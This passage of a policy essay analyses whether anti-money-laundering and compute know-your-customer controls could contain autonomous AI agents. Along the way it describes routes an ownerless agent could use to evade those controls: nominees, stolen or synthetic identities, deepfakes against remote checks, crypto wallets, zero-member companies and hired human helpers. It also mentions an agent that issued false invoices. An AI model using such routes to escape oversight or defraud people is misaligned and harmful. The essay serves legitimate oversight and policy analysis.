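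Agents put in charge of real businesses have almost always lost money. The seven agents in the invoice experiment spent about $2,800 on inference, or about $133 a day each, even though most of them were idle most of the time. They spent another $360 on other purchases. In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, an agent took over an existing phone app for 24 hours, gained five users and no revenue, and lost $447.

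The largest test of this kind ended in December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that the research company Andon Labs had Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon start five businesses each. Every business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card and a way to take payments. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, $89, because it spent little, but it also sold nothing. Translated by Tomorrow, one of the businesses listed in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, was very close to the lawful agent imagined above. It made one sale and lost $104.

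Three days is a short time to judge any business, and many run by humans would fail the same test. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes an earlier Andon Labs project, a café in Stockholm with human baristas and an AI manager. The café took in $5,700 in its first weeks and spent more than $16,000. Some of that spending was for setup, but it also included 3,000 rubber gloves, which are harder to justify.

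Longer trials exist, but they are small and known only from their owners' accounts. In *Can an AI agent pay for itself*, a funding pitch on Manifund, a developer in Poland describes giving an agent 21.50 USDC and a server that cost about $10 a day. After a month, the agent had earned 1.11 USDC, less than 0.4% of the server's cost. Its work seems to have been good enough, since it entered 50 bounties (paid tasks open to anyone) and came first in two, once against 128 people, but it could not find customers. The developer counted 15,155 services for sale to agents through the x402 payment protocol and found that the median one earned two cents a month.

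samiopenlife's *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, a blog post written in the voice of an AI agent, tells a similar story. After one early contract, the agent earned nothing more. Two publishing platforms closed its accounts without giving a reason, and a marketplace for agents rejected all its bids. No bank or financial intelligence unit was involved. If the account is accurate, platforms' own decisions about whom to serve did more to restrict this agent than AML controls did.

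A few results are better. The owner of an agent called Earendel writes in *I gave my AI agent $50* that it earned enough to buy its own $750 computer by selling products such as a pack of AI prompts. Most of the early attention came from the owner's Reddit post, which got more than 200,000 views. Eight people paid for a product that was free, perhaps because of the story behind it. It is hard to see how other agents could repeat this, especially in large numbers.

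Agents have made far more money from speculation than from work. Qu and colleagues mention Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and cryptocurrency wallet, which a BBC headline described as a crypto millionaire. They regard such projects as fragile because most depend on a single source of income, usually issuing a meme coin. But one windfall could be enough, since a million dollars would keep an agent running for about 20 years at $133 a day. A wealthy owner could also leave an agent an endowment. So agents may be able to fund themselves despite the evidence that they cannot hold down a job.

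### Will cheaper models close the gap?

Qu and colleagues expect the range of profitable work to grow as models become more efficient and computing costs fall. This is plausible for the cost side of the break-even condition, but the agent's potential customers can use the cheaper models too, which reduces the agent's revenue. A client who can have a document translated for a few cents has little reason to pay an agent $20 for it.

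Something like this is already happening to human freelancers. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that Upwork, one of the largest freelance platforms, has acknowledged that AI is hurting contracts of $500 or less. An analysis of more than 2.2 million Upwork projects from 2025 found that translation jobs had fallen by 20% and writing jobs by 32%. Contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% in the year to early 2026, but average income per contract fell by 13%. An agent with no reputation could get small, standardised jobs like these most easily.

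An agent would therefore need to sell something that a customer's own AI model cannot provide, and it is unclear what that would be. Fraud avoids this problem because a false invoice brings in money without giving the victim anything of value. If lawful margins shrink towards zero, the agents that support themselves may more often be thieves or lucky speculators than translators. The lawful-income gap would then matter less in practice than in theory, since AML controls do apply to thieves.

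### Computing power as a checkpoint

Whatever its source of income, an agent needs a computer to run on. This need has no good human equivalent. A drug wholesaler has to buy food, but asking him for identification when he does would not stop him. At level 2, shutting down the host stops the agent at once. Freezing its bank account stops it only when its prepaid services run out, and has no effect if it pays from a self-custodied wallet.

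Before today's agents existed, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that the US government apply banking's know-your-customer (KYC) checks to computing power. At the time, American cloud companies had no obligation to verify who was using their advanced AI chips. Under the proposal, they would identify customers who bought more than a threshold amount of computing power, keep records, and report any customers who matched a high-risk profile. The government could then tell the companies to deny access to particular customers.

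This was attractive because most cloud providers were in the United States, already measured usage for billing, and could cut a customer off at any time. Egan and Heim were mainly concerned with companies and foreign militaries developing powerful models, but in a footnote they considered an AI system that behaves like a computer worm and acquires computing power to copy itself. They suggested that checking that every buyer is a legitimate legal entity would help to prevent this.

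The difficulty is that Egan and Heim meant the threshold to catch developers who train the most advanced models, which takes an enormous amount of computing power. Their scheme does not cover running finished models. The agent in Poland needed only a $10-a-day server, and a threshold low enough to include it would also include many hobbyists and small businesses. That could be reasonable, since banks check even customers with very little money, but the scheme would be much larger than the one Egan and Heim proposed.

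Checking customers who buy access to a language model may work better than checking those who rent servers. In the seven-agent experiment, inference accounted for nearly nine-tenths of all spending. Only a few companies develop the strongest models, and they can refuse a customer as easily as a cloud provider can.

Resellers weaken both checkpoints. Qu and colleagues name two services, OpenRouter and AI/ML API, that sell access to language models and accept cryptocurrency, and they say cloud services with similar payment options are emerging. A model developer that sells through a reseller may know only the reseller, so the reseller would have to check the final customer. An agent could also avoid the developers by running a freely downloadable model on a rented machine, but it would still have to rent the machine from somebody.

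Qu and colleagues conclude from this that control by cloud providers and platforms can affect how common self-sovereign agents are but cannot prevent them from existing. That seems right, but how common they are matters a great deal. If customer checks left agents with only expensive resellers or weaker models, their costs would rise or their revenue would fall, and fewer would break even. The checks would most affect agents that were barely profitable.

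Checks at the point of sale would do less about agents with a human behind them. A criminal can rent a server in his own name and let his agent use it, just as a company can for its delegated agent. An agent that breaks into other people's computers or cloud accounts buys nothing, so there is no sale at which anyone could check it. The account's real owner, who gets the bill, is then probably the best hope of detection.

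## No legal identity

A cloud company can often choose whether to ask who its customers are, but a bank has to ask. For an agent, this looks like a serious obstacle:

1. A bank may open an account only for a person it has identified, meaning a human being or a legal person such as a company.
2. An AI agent is neither.
3. So an agent cannot open an account in its own name, however honestly it earned its money.
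4. The human offenders behind the leakage estimates nearly all had valid papers.
5. So those estimates understate how well the controls would work against agents.

The second premise is true today. As Qu and colleagues note, legal systems attribute what software does to its developers, deployers or operators. In 2025, for example, a federal judge in Florida let a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide proceed against the developers of a chatbot. Air Canada lost a case in which it argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the Air Canada case in a proposal for registering AI agents.

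The fourth premise is an assumption, though a fairly safe one. North America accounted for most of the seizures in the global estimate, and most adults there have some form of identity document.

The last step of this argument is the weakest. An agent without an account in its own name might use a willing person's name, a stolen or invented identity, or a company. It might also keep its money in a self-custodied wallet instead of a bank. The argument applies mainly to ownerless agents, because a criminal's agent or a delegated agent has a human behind it who can open the account.

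### People without papers

An agent that applies as itself is most like a person with no documents. Biometric Update's *New World Bank data shows 800M people worldwide still lack legal identity* reports that about 800 million people have no official proof of identity, down from more than a billion in 2017. Many of them are children whose births nobody registered.

It is harder to say how many people have no bank account for this reason. The World Bank's *Global Findex Database 2025* (2025), a survey of nearly 150,000 adults, found that 79% of adults had an account in 2024 and 1.3 billion did not. The main reason was a lack of money. In the 2017 survey, roughly a fifth of adults without an account at a financial institution cited missing documents. Since people could give several reasons, the share who lacked an account only because of missing documents must be smaller.

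The share of people without papers who fail to get an account would be a more useful figure. The nearest to it is from the World Bank's identification programme, which found that around one in three people without an ID reported difficulty using financial services. We would expect a much higher number if identity checks were as decisive as the argument assumes. But some of the other two-thirds may never have tried to use a bank, and some of those who had difficulty may have eventually got an account.

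Banks probably exclude agents that apply as themselves more completely than they exclude undocumented people, who have options that agents lack. Governments want people without papers to have accounts, and many let banks offer them a basic account with low limits on weaker evidence of identity. An employer or local official can also vouch for a person, who may get papers later and can live on cash in the meantime.

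On the other hand, undocumented people often have little money, and it is unclear how hard they would try to get into the financial system if they had more. An agent with a steady income would have a stronger reason to try. The most obvious way is to use someone else's account, as undocumented people already do with relatives' accounts.

### A willing human

A nominee is a person who lends their name to an account or company that somebody else controls. Nominees are common in ordinary business as well as in crime. *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021), a conference draft about banks' identity checks, explains that a professional nominee may act for hundreds of companies without knowing what they do or who owns them.

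An ownerless agent has no relatives to use as nominees, but it could try to hire someone. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a platform on which agents can already pay people to do tasks in the physical world. They worry mainly about agents exploiting workers or recruiting them for crimes, but an agent could also hire a nominee in a similar way.

The agent would then have a problem of trust. In the eyes of the bank and the law, the money belongs to the nominee, who could simply keep it. A company in the same position could sue. The drug wholesaler could not go to court either, but he has friends, family and the threat of violence. An agent has no standing in court and would find it hard to frighten anyone, so it would probably have to pay its nominee well or accept some theft. For an agent that barely breaks even, either could be fatal. (An agent that spends its income immediately would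 at least leave little to steal.)

A nominee also gives the authorities somebody to question and, if the arrangement is illegal, to prosecute. The nominee can lose interest, get frightened or close the account. In that sense the agent is no longer fully ownerless, because at least one identifiable person can cut off some of its money. The nominee may have little reason to do so, however, because the fee lasts only as long as the agent does.

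### Stolen and invented identities

A stolen identity belongs to a real person who has not agreed to its use. A synthetic identity combines real and invented details into a customer who does not exist. Both give the bank a name to check, so the agent's own lack of identity documents matters only if somebody notices the deception.

Human fraudsters already use both, so their record is more relevant to agents than the leakage estimates are. A 2019 white paper from the US Federal Reserve quoted an estimate by ID Analytics that traditional fraud models failed to flag 85% to 95% of the applicants the company considered likely to be synthetic. ID Analytics sold fraud detection, so it had an obvious interest in a high number, and banks have other checks besides their fraud models. Still, a made-up customer has one advantage over a stolen name, because no real person will receive a strange letter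 from the bank and complain.

Most fraudsters who invent customers do so to borrow money and disappear, so the bank eventually discovers the fraud through the loss. An agent that only received and spent its own income would cause no such loss, so the bank would have less reason to look at the account again unless its monitoring flagged something unusual.

But an agent that lies about who it is to open an account loses its best protection, which is that it breaks no law. That was why AML controls could not easily stop the translating agent in the last section. The lie gives the bank grounds to close the account and investigators an offence to investigate. Safety training may also make a model unwilling to deceive a bank, although Qwen's false invoices suggest that nobody should count on this. How often the deception would succeed depends largely on remote checks of faces and documents, which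 have more to do with the agent's lack of a body than its lack of a legal identity.

### A company with no human members

A company is a legal person, so it can hold an account even though it isn't human. Humans normally own companies, but Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that a company may not need human owners.

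Bayern's argument is about the limited liability company (LLC), a common form of small business in the United States. Its owners are called members, and a private contract called the operating agreement sets most of its internal rules. In Bayern's scenario, someone founds an LLC as its only member, adopts an operating agreement under which the company acts as a piece of software decides, and then leaves. If the company survives, it can own property and make contracts with no human in control. The software is still not a legal person, but it can act through the company, which is one.

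Many state laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern read this as a default rule that the operating agreement can replace, which would allow the company to survive.

Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, accepted the argument and found it alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki defined algorithmic entities as companies and other legal entities that no human controls, and argued that most countries' laws allow them in some form. LoPucki expected them to do best in crime and terrorism, where their advantage over human-controlled entities would be greatest. A government would struggle to ban them, because it often does not know who controls the companies it registers. Companies can also move to another jurisdiction, and jurisdictions compete for their registration fees.

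There are good objections. The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2019) that Bayern had misread the statutes. A judge might well agree, since legislators were hardly thinking of empty companies when they made LLC law flexible. Some countries also prohibit companies with nobody in charge. Britain, for instance, requires every company to have at least one human director. And even in America, a human has to cooperate at least once, to found the LLC.

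It may not matter much who is right about the statutes because, as LoPucki points out, registries often cannot tell who controls a company. This would help an agent just as much if the company had a human member who paid no attention to it.

### When a bank finds no owner

A company that exists on paper still has to open a bank account. Under the Financial Action Task Force's standard, the bank first looks for the people who ultimately own a controlling share of the company, often defined as 25% or more. If it finds nobody or is left in doubt, it looks for anyone who controls the company by other means. If it still finds nobody, it identifies the company's senior manager. A bank that cannot complete these steps should refuse the account.

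The last step exists because a legitimate company may have no 25% owner, for example if it has a thousand small shareholders. Finding no beneficial owner therefore does not by itself disqualify a company. A company run by software would fail only at the last step, because it has no manager to identify, and it could pass that step by paying a person to be its manager.

EU rules follow the same sequence. Under a regulation that applies from July 2027, a bank that finds no beneficial owner must record that fact, and identify and verify the customer's senior managers. Since 2018, banks in the United States have had to identify every individual who owns 25% or more of a company and, even if there are no such owners, one individual with significant responsibility for running it.

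On paper, all three sets of rules exclude a company with no humans in it. They are much less effective against a company with one human who signs what the software produces, so for an agent, using a company is mostly a more elaborate way of using a nominee.

The United States has made companies harder to trace outside the banking system. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 was supposed to make most small companies report their owners to the Treasury agency FinCEN. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted every company created in the United States and kept the requirement only for certain foreign ones. Banks must still do their own checks, so the exemption changes little for an agent that wants a bank account. It matters more for a company that avoids banks and only rents servers or signs contracts, since there may be no federal record of who owns it.

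However, a register is only useful if somebody checks it. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) found in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* that the UK register of company owners listed an owner as Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven. The UK began to require identity verification in November 2025.

### Asking for an anonymous company

The best evidence on how these rules work in practice comes from experiments by the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, who emailed firms and recorded what the firms asked for. The customers' situation was unusually close to an agent's, because they never appeared in person. The experiments also counted failed attempts, which the leakage estimates leave out.

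The first experiment, in 2010 and 2011, tested company formation agents, the businesses that set up companies for others. Findley and his collaborators found 3,773 of them through internet searches, nearly half in the United States. Posing as 21 invented consultants with common male names from different countries, they wrote to ask how much a company would cost and which identity documents they would have to send. They gave ordinary reasons for wanting a company, such as limiting liability and paying less tax. If a firm did not answer, they wrote again after about a week. Each firm received two approaches at least three months apart, for a total of 7,146.

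The international rules require the firm to establish who really owns the company. The researchers counted a reply as fully compliant if the firm asked for a certified copy of a photo ID, partially compliant if it would accept an uncertified copy, and non-compliant if it would form the company without any ID. They repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, approaching a larger pool of firms about 5,400 times.

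| Outcome | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Certified ID required | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Uncertified ID required | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| No ID required | 8.7% | 10% |

(The published figures for the second round add up to slightly more than 100%.)

By the most direct measure, an applicant without papers failed about nine times out of ten. But in most of those cases the firm didn't reply, and many firms may never answer foreigners. Among the firms that replied, 78% turned the applicant away or demanded ID in the first round, and about 75% did in the second. Those figures are probably a better estimate of how often the controls lead to a refusal, although some firms will have refused for commercial reasons.

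A 75% refusal rate is far better than an interception rate of 0.2%, but it gives much less protection against a customer who can keep asking. Findley and colleagues calculate that an applicant would have to approach an average of 11 firms to get an offer of an anonymous company, based on their first round, or 10 based on their second. At one success in ten, someone who wrote to 20 firms would have an 88% chance of at least one offer.

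Rich countries did worse than the offshore centres they criticise. In the first round, an applicant had to approach more than 25 firms offshore but only about 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. American firms rarely answered, but more than 40% of those that did asked for no ID. The researchers doubt that the rules became more effective over the decade, even though governments had tightened them. They are cautious about the small decline because the two pools of firms differed.

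These numbers may overstate how well a real agent would do. The researchers recorded offers but did not buy the companies, so some firms might have asked for documents later. A company without an account is also of limited use. But in both rounds, nearly half the replies came from firms that would have accepted either no ID or an uncertified copy, so an applicant with a borrowed or stolen identity might have done considerably better than one with none.

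### Asking banks for an account

In the second experiment, the researchers set up 12 entities around the world and asked 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediary firms for accounts, according to *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), an article from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists. Unlike the consultants in the company experiment, these customers were real, because lying to a bank can be a crime. The entities legally existed or were still being formed, the research assistants wrote under their own names, and one of the researchers was the true owner.

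The researchers mainly wanted to see whether banks treated risky customers differently, as the rules require. Some companies were from Australia or New Zealand. Others were from tax havens or countries with a reputation for corruption, and those meant to suggest a risk of terrorist financing were from Pakistan. Some emails added that the owner would not reveal his identity because secrecy was of the utmost importance. The researchers also varied the company's stated turnover from $500,000 to $30 million.

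Findley and colleagues sent 15,563 emails to banks and received replies to 22.7%. Most of the non-replies probably did not reflect a judgement about risk, because roughly 75% of the banks had also ignored a harmless test message beforehand. The team tried to telephone 95 of those banks and could not reach most of them.

*Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) concludes that the banks that did answer distinguished only marginally, if at all, between high-risk and low-risk companies. They were also no keener on companies with a larger turnover. The paper suggests that banks follow fixed routines instead of weighing up each customer. But in a survey of 116 scholars of international political economy, the average prediction was that banks would react strongly to risk.

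The exceptions matter for agents. In the 2021 draft, banks refused more often when the owner demanded secrecy or the company came from Pakistan. They did not ask those customers for more proof of identity, but mostly just accepted or rejected them.

An agent that admitted to having no owner would look at least as suspicious to a bank as the customer who demanded secrecy. But an agent with a company and a human name to put on the form might look like any other small business. If banks follow routines, an agent's chances of approval depend mainly on whether its application fits them. The controls would then wrongly treat an honest ownerless agent more harshly than one that hid behind a person.

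Banks and intermediaries may also have trouble telling a nominee from an owner. About a third of their requests for identity documents did not specify that the documents had to belong to the company's real owner, so a passport from the representative who wrote the email would apparently have been enough. This is the best available evidence against the argument from legal identity, because it suggests that a bank can check someone's identity and still learn nothing about who controls the money.

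Still, the experiment measured emailed replies, not working accounts. A bank that seems satisfied in its first email can ask harder questions later, and the researchers had genuine papers to send if it did. The result is better evidence of banks' attention to risk than of the chance that an applicant without papers would get an account.

### Money without an account

Someone who opens a bank account through a nominee, a false identity or a company still has to put a human name on the bank's form, but anyone can create a self-custodied wallet without filling one in. Qu and colleagues consider such wallets necessary for a self-sovereign agent because agents have no human identity to show a bank.

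So even if the first three steps of the argument are true, the agent may not be contained. It can hold and spend money in a cryptocurrency wallet even though it cannot open an account. Human launderers can use wallets too, but most of what they want to buy is sold for ordinary money, whereas some of an agent's suppliers already take cryptocurrency.

Lacking an account probably limits an agent's earning more than its spending. Most businesses pay by card or bank transfer, and many want an invoice from a supplier they can identify. An agent with only a wallet has to find customers who will pay in cryptocurrency, and that market is small so far, as the case of the agent in Poland showed. An ownerless translation agent could do good work and still fail because potential customers had no convenient way to pay it.

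This kind of containment would weaken if more people started paying in stablecoins. It could be stronger than it looks if regulated companies refused money from agents' wallets. Whether the authorities or a stablecoin's issuer can freeze funds already in a wallet does not depend on knowing who owns the wallet.

### "Know your agent"

In 2026, banks, card networks and regulators started to work out how to identify agents as well as customers. One reason to do so was that banks had not built their identity and fraud controls for software acting as the customer, according to two industry leaders cited in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026).

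The slogan for the new approach is "know your agent". In *‘Know your agent’*, Gordon (2026) quotes Zhuoqun Bian of the Chinese company Ant Digital Technologies, who summed it up in three questions: "Who's the agent? Who does it belong to? Who authorized it?" In September, Ant Digital's sister company Ant International began working with Visa and Mastercard on a common framework that would let card networks, digital wallets and marketplaces recognise one another's trusted agents. The work is taking place through an industry platform convened by Singapore's central bank.

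Regulators have so far mostly raised questions. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) describes guidance that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published in November. Under the guidance, firms should prepare to establish that they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. The FCA also wants them to consider whether to accept payments from a digital wallet that an agent controls. The regulated firm remains responsible for following the rules, even if another company built its AI system. *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that officials elsewhere are also asking how to tell whether a customer's agent has authority to move money.

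For delegated agents this is a clear improvement. If the bank knows that the owner allowed £200, it can stop a payment of £202 and contact the owner. The benefit is smaller for a criminal's agent, because the criminal can truthfully register as its owner and authorise everything it does, although police could still use the record to identify the criminal.

An ownerless agent has no answer to Bian's second question. In principle that should exclude it, and the exclusion could be severe if every shop, bank and cloud company accepted only registered agents. Blycha and colleagues propose a similar scheme, in which agents would be legal objects in a register, each tied to at least one identified legal person. They argue that today's technical protocols can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. They list participants outside the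 framework among the limits of their design.

That limit is serious for containment, because an agent that cannot register can present itself as an ordinary human customer, and a shop that has never checked whether its customers are human will not notice. Know-your-agent rules therefore work on ownerless agents only if businesses can also recognise agents posing as humans, or if they check humans more strictly than they do now. Stricter checks on humans would bring back the problem of people without papers, in online shops as well as banks.

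### Should an agent be a legal person?

One response is to give ownerless agents a legal identity. Qu and colleagues discuss a limited version for self-sovereign agents, similar to the legal personality of companies. An agent could be sued, fined or ordered to stop, and might have to carry insurance or deposit a bond. The argument is that people harmed by an agent need a defendant with money, and the person who launched it may be impossible to find. This argument doesn't depend on the agent having feelings or deserving human rights.

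Registered accounts could also help contain ownerless agents, because a bank could monitor the accounts and a court could order the bank to freeze them. If these agents are going to hold money anyway, a regulator might prefer them to hold it in a bank.

The usual objection to giving agents legal personality is that it would protect the humans responsible. Somebody could launch a harmful agent that holds little money and tell its victims to sue the agent. Qu and colleagues share this worry about full personhood. They would allow an agent's assets to be frozen or seized while still holding liable anyone who materially enables its deployment or benefits from it. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and the Commission did not adopt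 the proposed status.

Legal personality would also remove the obstacle this section began with. An agent that could be a customer in its own right would no longer need a nominee who might rob it or a false name that might expose it, and ordinary businesses could pay it. Whether granting it is wise depends on how well exclusion works now. If most ownerless agents could easily get by with wallets and nominees, the authorities would lose little and see more of what the agents do. But if most of them can't break even because they lack an account, personality would help them survive.

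The second possibility seems more likely for now, because agents earn so little from customers who pay in cryptocurrency. The agents that registered would also tend to be those willing to obey a court, and an agent that expected a freeze could keep using its wallet instead.

The state also does not need to create a new kind of legal person to take an agent's money. American prosecutors already bring civil forfeiture cases against property, naming a sum of cash or a car as the defendant, and courts have long been able to seize a ship without first finding its owner. A law could treat an ownerless agent's funds the same way, which would let the authorities act against the funds without giving the agent a right to an account.

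## No physical presence

A court can seize money without finding its owner, but police usually get to criminal money by finding a person or cash. An AI agent has no body and its money was never in cash, so some AML controls don't work against it. But an agent also can't do some things a bank may ask of any customer, such as visiting a branch or collecting a letter.

### Banknotes and bodies

Much of the evidence on money laundering comes from drug dealing and other crimes that pay in cash, which is awkward to handle. An American banknote weighs about a gram, so a drug wholesaler with $300,000 in twenties has about 15 kilograms of notes to store, move and eventually hand to somebody. A bank has to report a large cash deposit, customs officers can open his suitcase, and detectives can follow him.

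An agent avoids all this because its customers pay electronically. It skips placement, the stage at which a launderer is most exposed, and nobody has to carry anything across a border. Detectives also cannot follow or arrest an agent. If the leakage estimates describe people who faced these risks, the estimates should overstate how often the authorities would catch an agent.

This argument works well for drug wholesalers, but they are no longer typical offenders. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) reported in February 2026 that fraud made up more than 40% of all crimes in the UK, and that online scam cases in Singapore had risen by 61% in two years. These figures measure the number of crimes, not the money involved, and some fraud still happens offline. But a fraudster whose victims pay by bank transfer also skips placement. The agent therefore has a much smaller advantage over him than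 over the wholesaler, and he is probably the better comparison.

Electronic money also has a drawback for the agent, because a bank transfer immediately creates a record of the sender, recipient and time, while cash leaves no record until somebody deposits it. If a bank turns the wholesaler away, he can still spend his cash in restaurants. An agent's nearest substitute for cash is a self-custodied wallet, but most blockchains publish every payment.

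Arrest stops an offender from operating even if nobody finds his money. The equivalent for an agent is shutting down the computer it runs on, which requires no trial, but somebody has to know which computer that is.

### Opening an account from a distance

An AI agent cannot appear in person, which would be a serious handicap if banks required customers to do so, but many no longer do. *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), a report from Hong Kong's banking regulator, the HKMA, states that the share of accounts opened remotely was 74% in the last quarter of 2025.

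Hong Kong is a rich city with good internet access, so the share is probably lower than 74% in many other places. But an applicant needs only one bank that does not require a visit, and banks without any branches now operate in many countries. Some of the other 26% in Hong Kong may also have visited a branch out of habit rather than because their bank required it.

Not having a face is still an obstacle for an AI agent that tries to open an account remotely. Typically, the customer sends a picture of an identity document and then shows their face to a phone camera, and software checks that the two match and that the face belongs to a live person.

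Deepfakes, which are AI-made images, video or audio that imitate real people, have made this easier. FATF's *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* (2025) describes how criminals in one country combined their own details with their victims' to create synthetic identities, which they used to open bank accounts and get past facial recognition. In the same paper, the EU police agency Europol warns that ready-made tools now let unskilled offenders do what used to take expertise, while skilled offenders use AI to automate their attacks. The paper describes cases but gives no success rates, so it is unclear how often deepfakes get past facial recognition.

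American banks have reported many more deepfakes since 2023, according to a summary of a November 2024 FinCEN alert by The Paypers, a payments news site. Most of these cases involved altered or invented identity documents. Criminals used some of the accounts opened this way as funnel accounts, which collect money from many sources before passing it on. Reports may have increased because there were more deepfakes or because banks were more alert to them.

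In most cases, banks missed the fakes when the account was opened and found them when they reviewed the same documents later. By then, an agent might already have spent what it earned.

Remote checks on businesses have the same weakness, though they can still work. FATF describes a bank that noticed odd transactions on a company's account and asked for photographs of its premises. The bank's software found that the background of the photographs closely resembled a counterfeit document from an earlier high-risk customer, and the bank concluded that the business was probably fictitious. An honest agent that sells translations would also have no premises to photograph, so it would have to admit that or lie.

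### Can models pass identity checks?

RepliBench, a benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures whether models have the abilities they would need to copy themselves across the internet, including passing the know-your-customer checks required for financial services and buying computing power. When the institute introduced the benchmark in April 2025, it reported that models could rent servers from cloud companies but struggled with the identity checks.

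AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, gives later results for 11 of the benchmark's 20 task groups. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing themselves on new machines and staying there.

AISI gives no separate score for identity checks, so the 60% figure is not a pass rate for them. It also warns that its tasks are simplified versions of the real ones, and a real bank can review an account again later, as the American banks did. But the models in these tests are now well over a year old, and today's are far more capable. Relying on identity checks to remain difficult for them would be unwise, especially when the check consists of images and text.

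### Hiring a body

An AI agent that cannot pass for a person can try to hire a person instead. Criminals already use money mules, people who receive money in their own accounts and pass it on, usually for a fee. FATF describes a scenario in which AI agents recruit and manage hundreds of mules and launder millions of dollars a month through gambling sites. FATF says several of its scenarios come from real cases, but it does not say whether this is one of them.

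Like a nominee, a human helper brings back the human weaknesses that AML controls rely on. A helper can get frightened, be arrested, or reveal what they know. A prosecutor can offer a shorter sentence in return for evidence, and a rival or an investigator can pay for it.

There is little direct evidence about people who work for agents, but North Korea's remote IT workers offer a close comparison. The North Korean government places them in jobs at foreign companies and takes most of their pay. They live mainly in North Korea, China and Russia. Like an agent, they can do the work from anywhere but cannot show up at an American address or open an account as themselves, so they rely on local helpers. American police can rarely reach the workers themselves.

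Many of these helpers run "laptop farms". An employer posts a work laptop to what it believes is the new employee's home, and the helper keeps it running there while the real worker uses it from abroad. Others lend their names, appear in job interviews or take drug tests.

The scheme makes a lot of money. Gerut (2026), in *North Korean IT workers are stealing remote jobs and raking in billions*, cites UN figures of $250 million to $600 million a year in salaries. The US Treasury's estimate for 2024 is nearly $800 million, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. (Neither estimate is precise, and they may not cover the same things. North Korea earns more from stealing cryptocurrency, as in the theft from the exchange Bybit.)

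### What happened to the helpers

American courts have now convicted enough helpers to give some idea of what helpers cost and how long they operate. The table combines Gerut's account of the case against Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, who are not related, with two cases from the Justice Department's May 2026 press release, *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*.

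| Helper | Time in operation | Salaries paid by employers | Paid to the helper | Helper's share | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matthew Knoot | 13 months | over $250,000 | $15,100 | 6% | 18 months |
| Erick Prince | about 4 years | over $943,000 | $89,000 | 9% | 18 months |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | about 3 years | over $5 million | $600,000 together | 12% | 9 years and nearly 8 years |

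These shares are rough, because other people helped in at least two of the schemes and would have wanted money too. Still, hiring someone to provide a physical presence seems to cost about a tenth of income. A North Korean programmer on an American salary can easily afford that, but an agent that barely breaks even could not.

Even this may understate how much an American identity is worth. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*, reports an FBI warning that North Koreans increasingly get a job and pay a freelancer in a country such as Pakistan, India or Nigeria a fraction of the salary to do it. They are then selling access to a job that the freelancer could not have got, rather than their own labour. An agent would be in a similar position, since its work is cheap and its main difficulty is finding someone to pay for it. But a salary obtained this way is the proceeds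 of fraud, so the lawful-income gap would not protect the agent.

The helpers did turn out to be the weak point. Knoot's role ended when the FBI searched his home, while two North Koreans charged alongside Prince are still fugitives. One arrest can also expose other people. Christina Chapman kept 90 laptops in her Arizona home and helped North Koreans get jobs at 309 companies, which brought in $17.1 million. After her arrest in May 2024, the authorities seized the website of Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who had managed as many as 871 identities and had sent her a computer. Polish police arrested him later that year. According to CyberScoop, Chapman was sentenced to 102 months in prison and Didenko agreed to forfeit more than $1.4 million.

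But the authorities were slow. The shortest run in the table lasted thirteen months, and in October 2026 prosecutors charged two more Americans, Michael Bostelle and Juan Pena, with hosting laptops from 2019 to 2026. These are only the helpers investigators found. An agent that needed a year of uninterrupted income to build a reserve could have got it through any of them.

The prosecutions also cover only a small part of the scheme. The cases of Chapman, the two Wangs, Knoot, Prince, and Bostelle and Pena involve about $26 million in total over several years, roughly a tenth of the lowest estimate for a single year. However, the estimates cover the whole world and these cases only the United States, and there have been other convictions. Enforcement has grown since. In 2025, the Justice Department announced searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms and the seizure of 29 financial accounts.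 In September 2026, federal agents raided more than 40 homes in Texas and took 187 laptops and other devices. If AML controls work on agents only through their helpers, they will need this sort of enforcement.

### Helpers who know little

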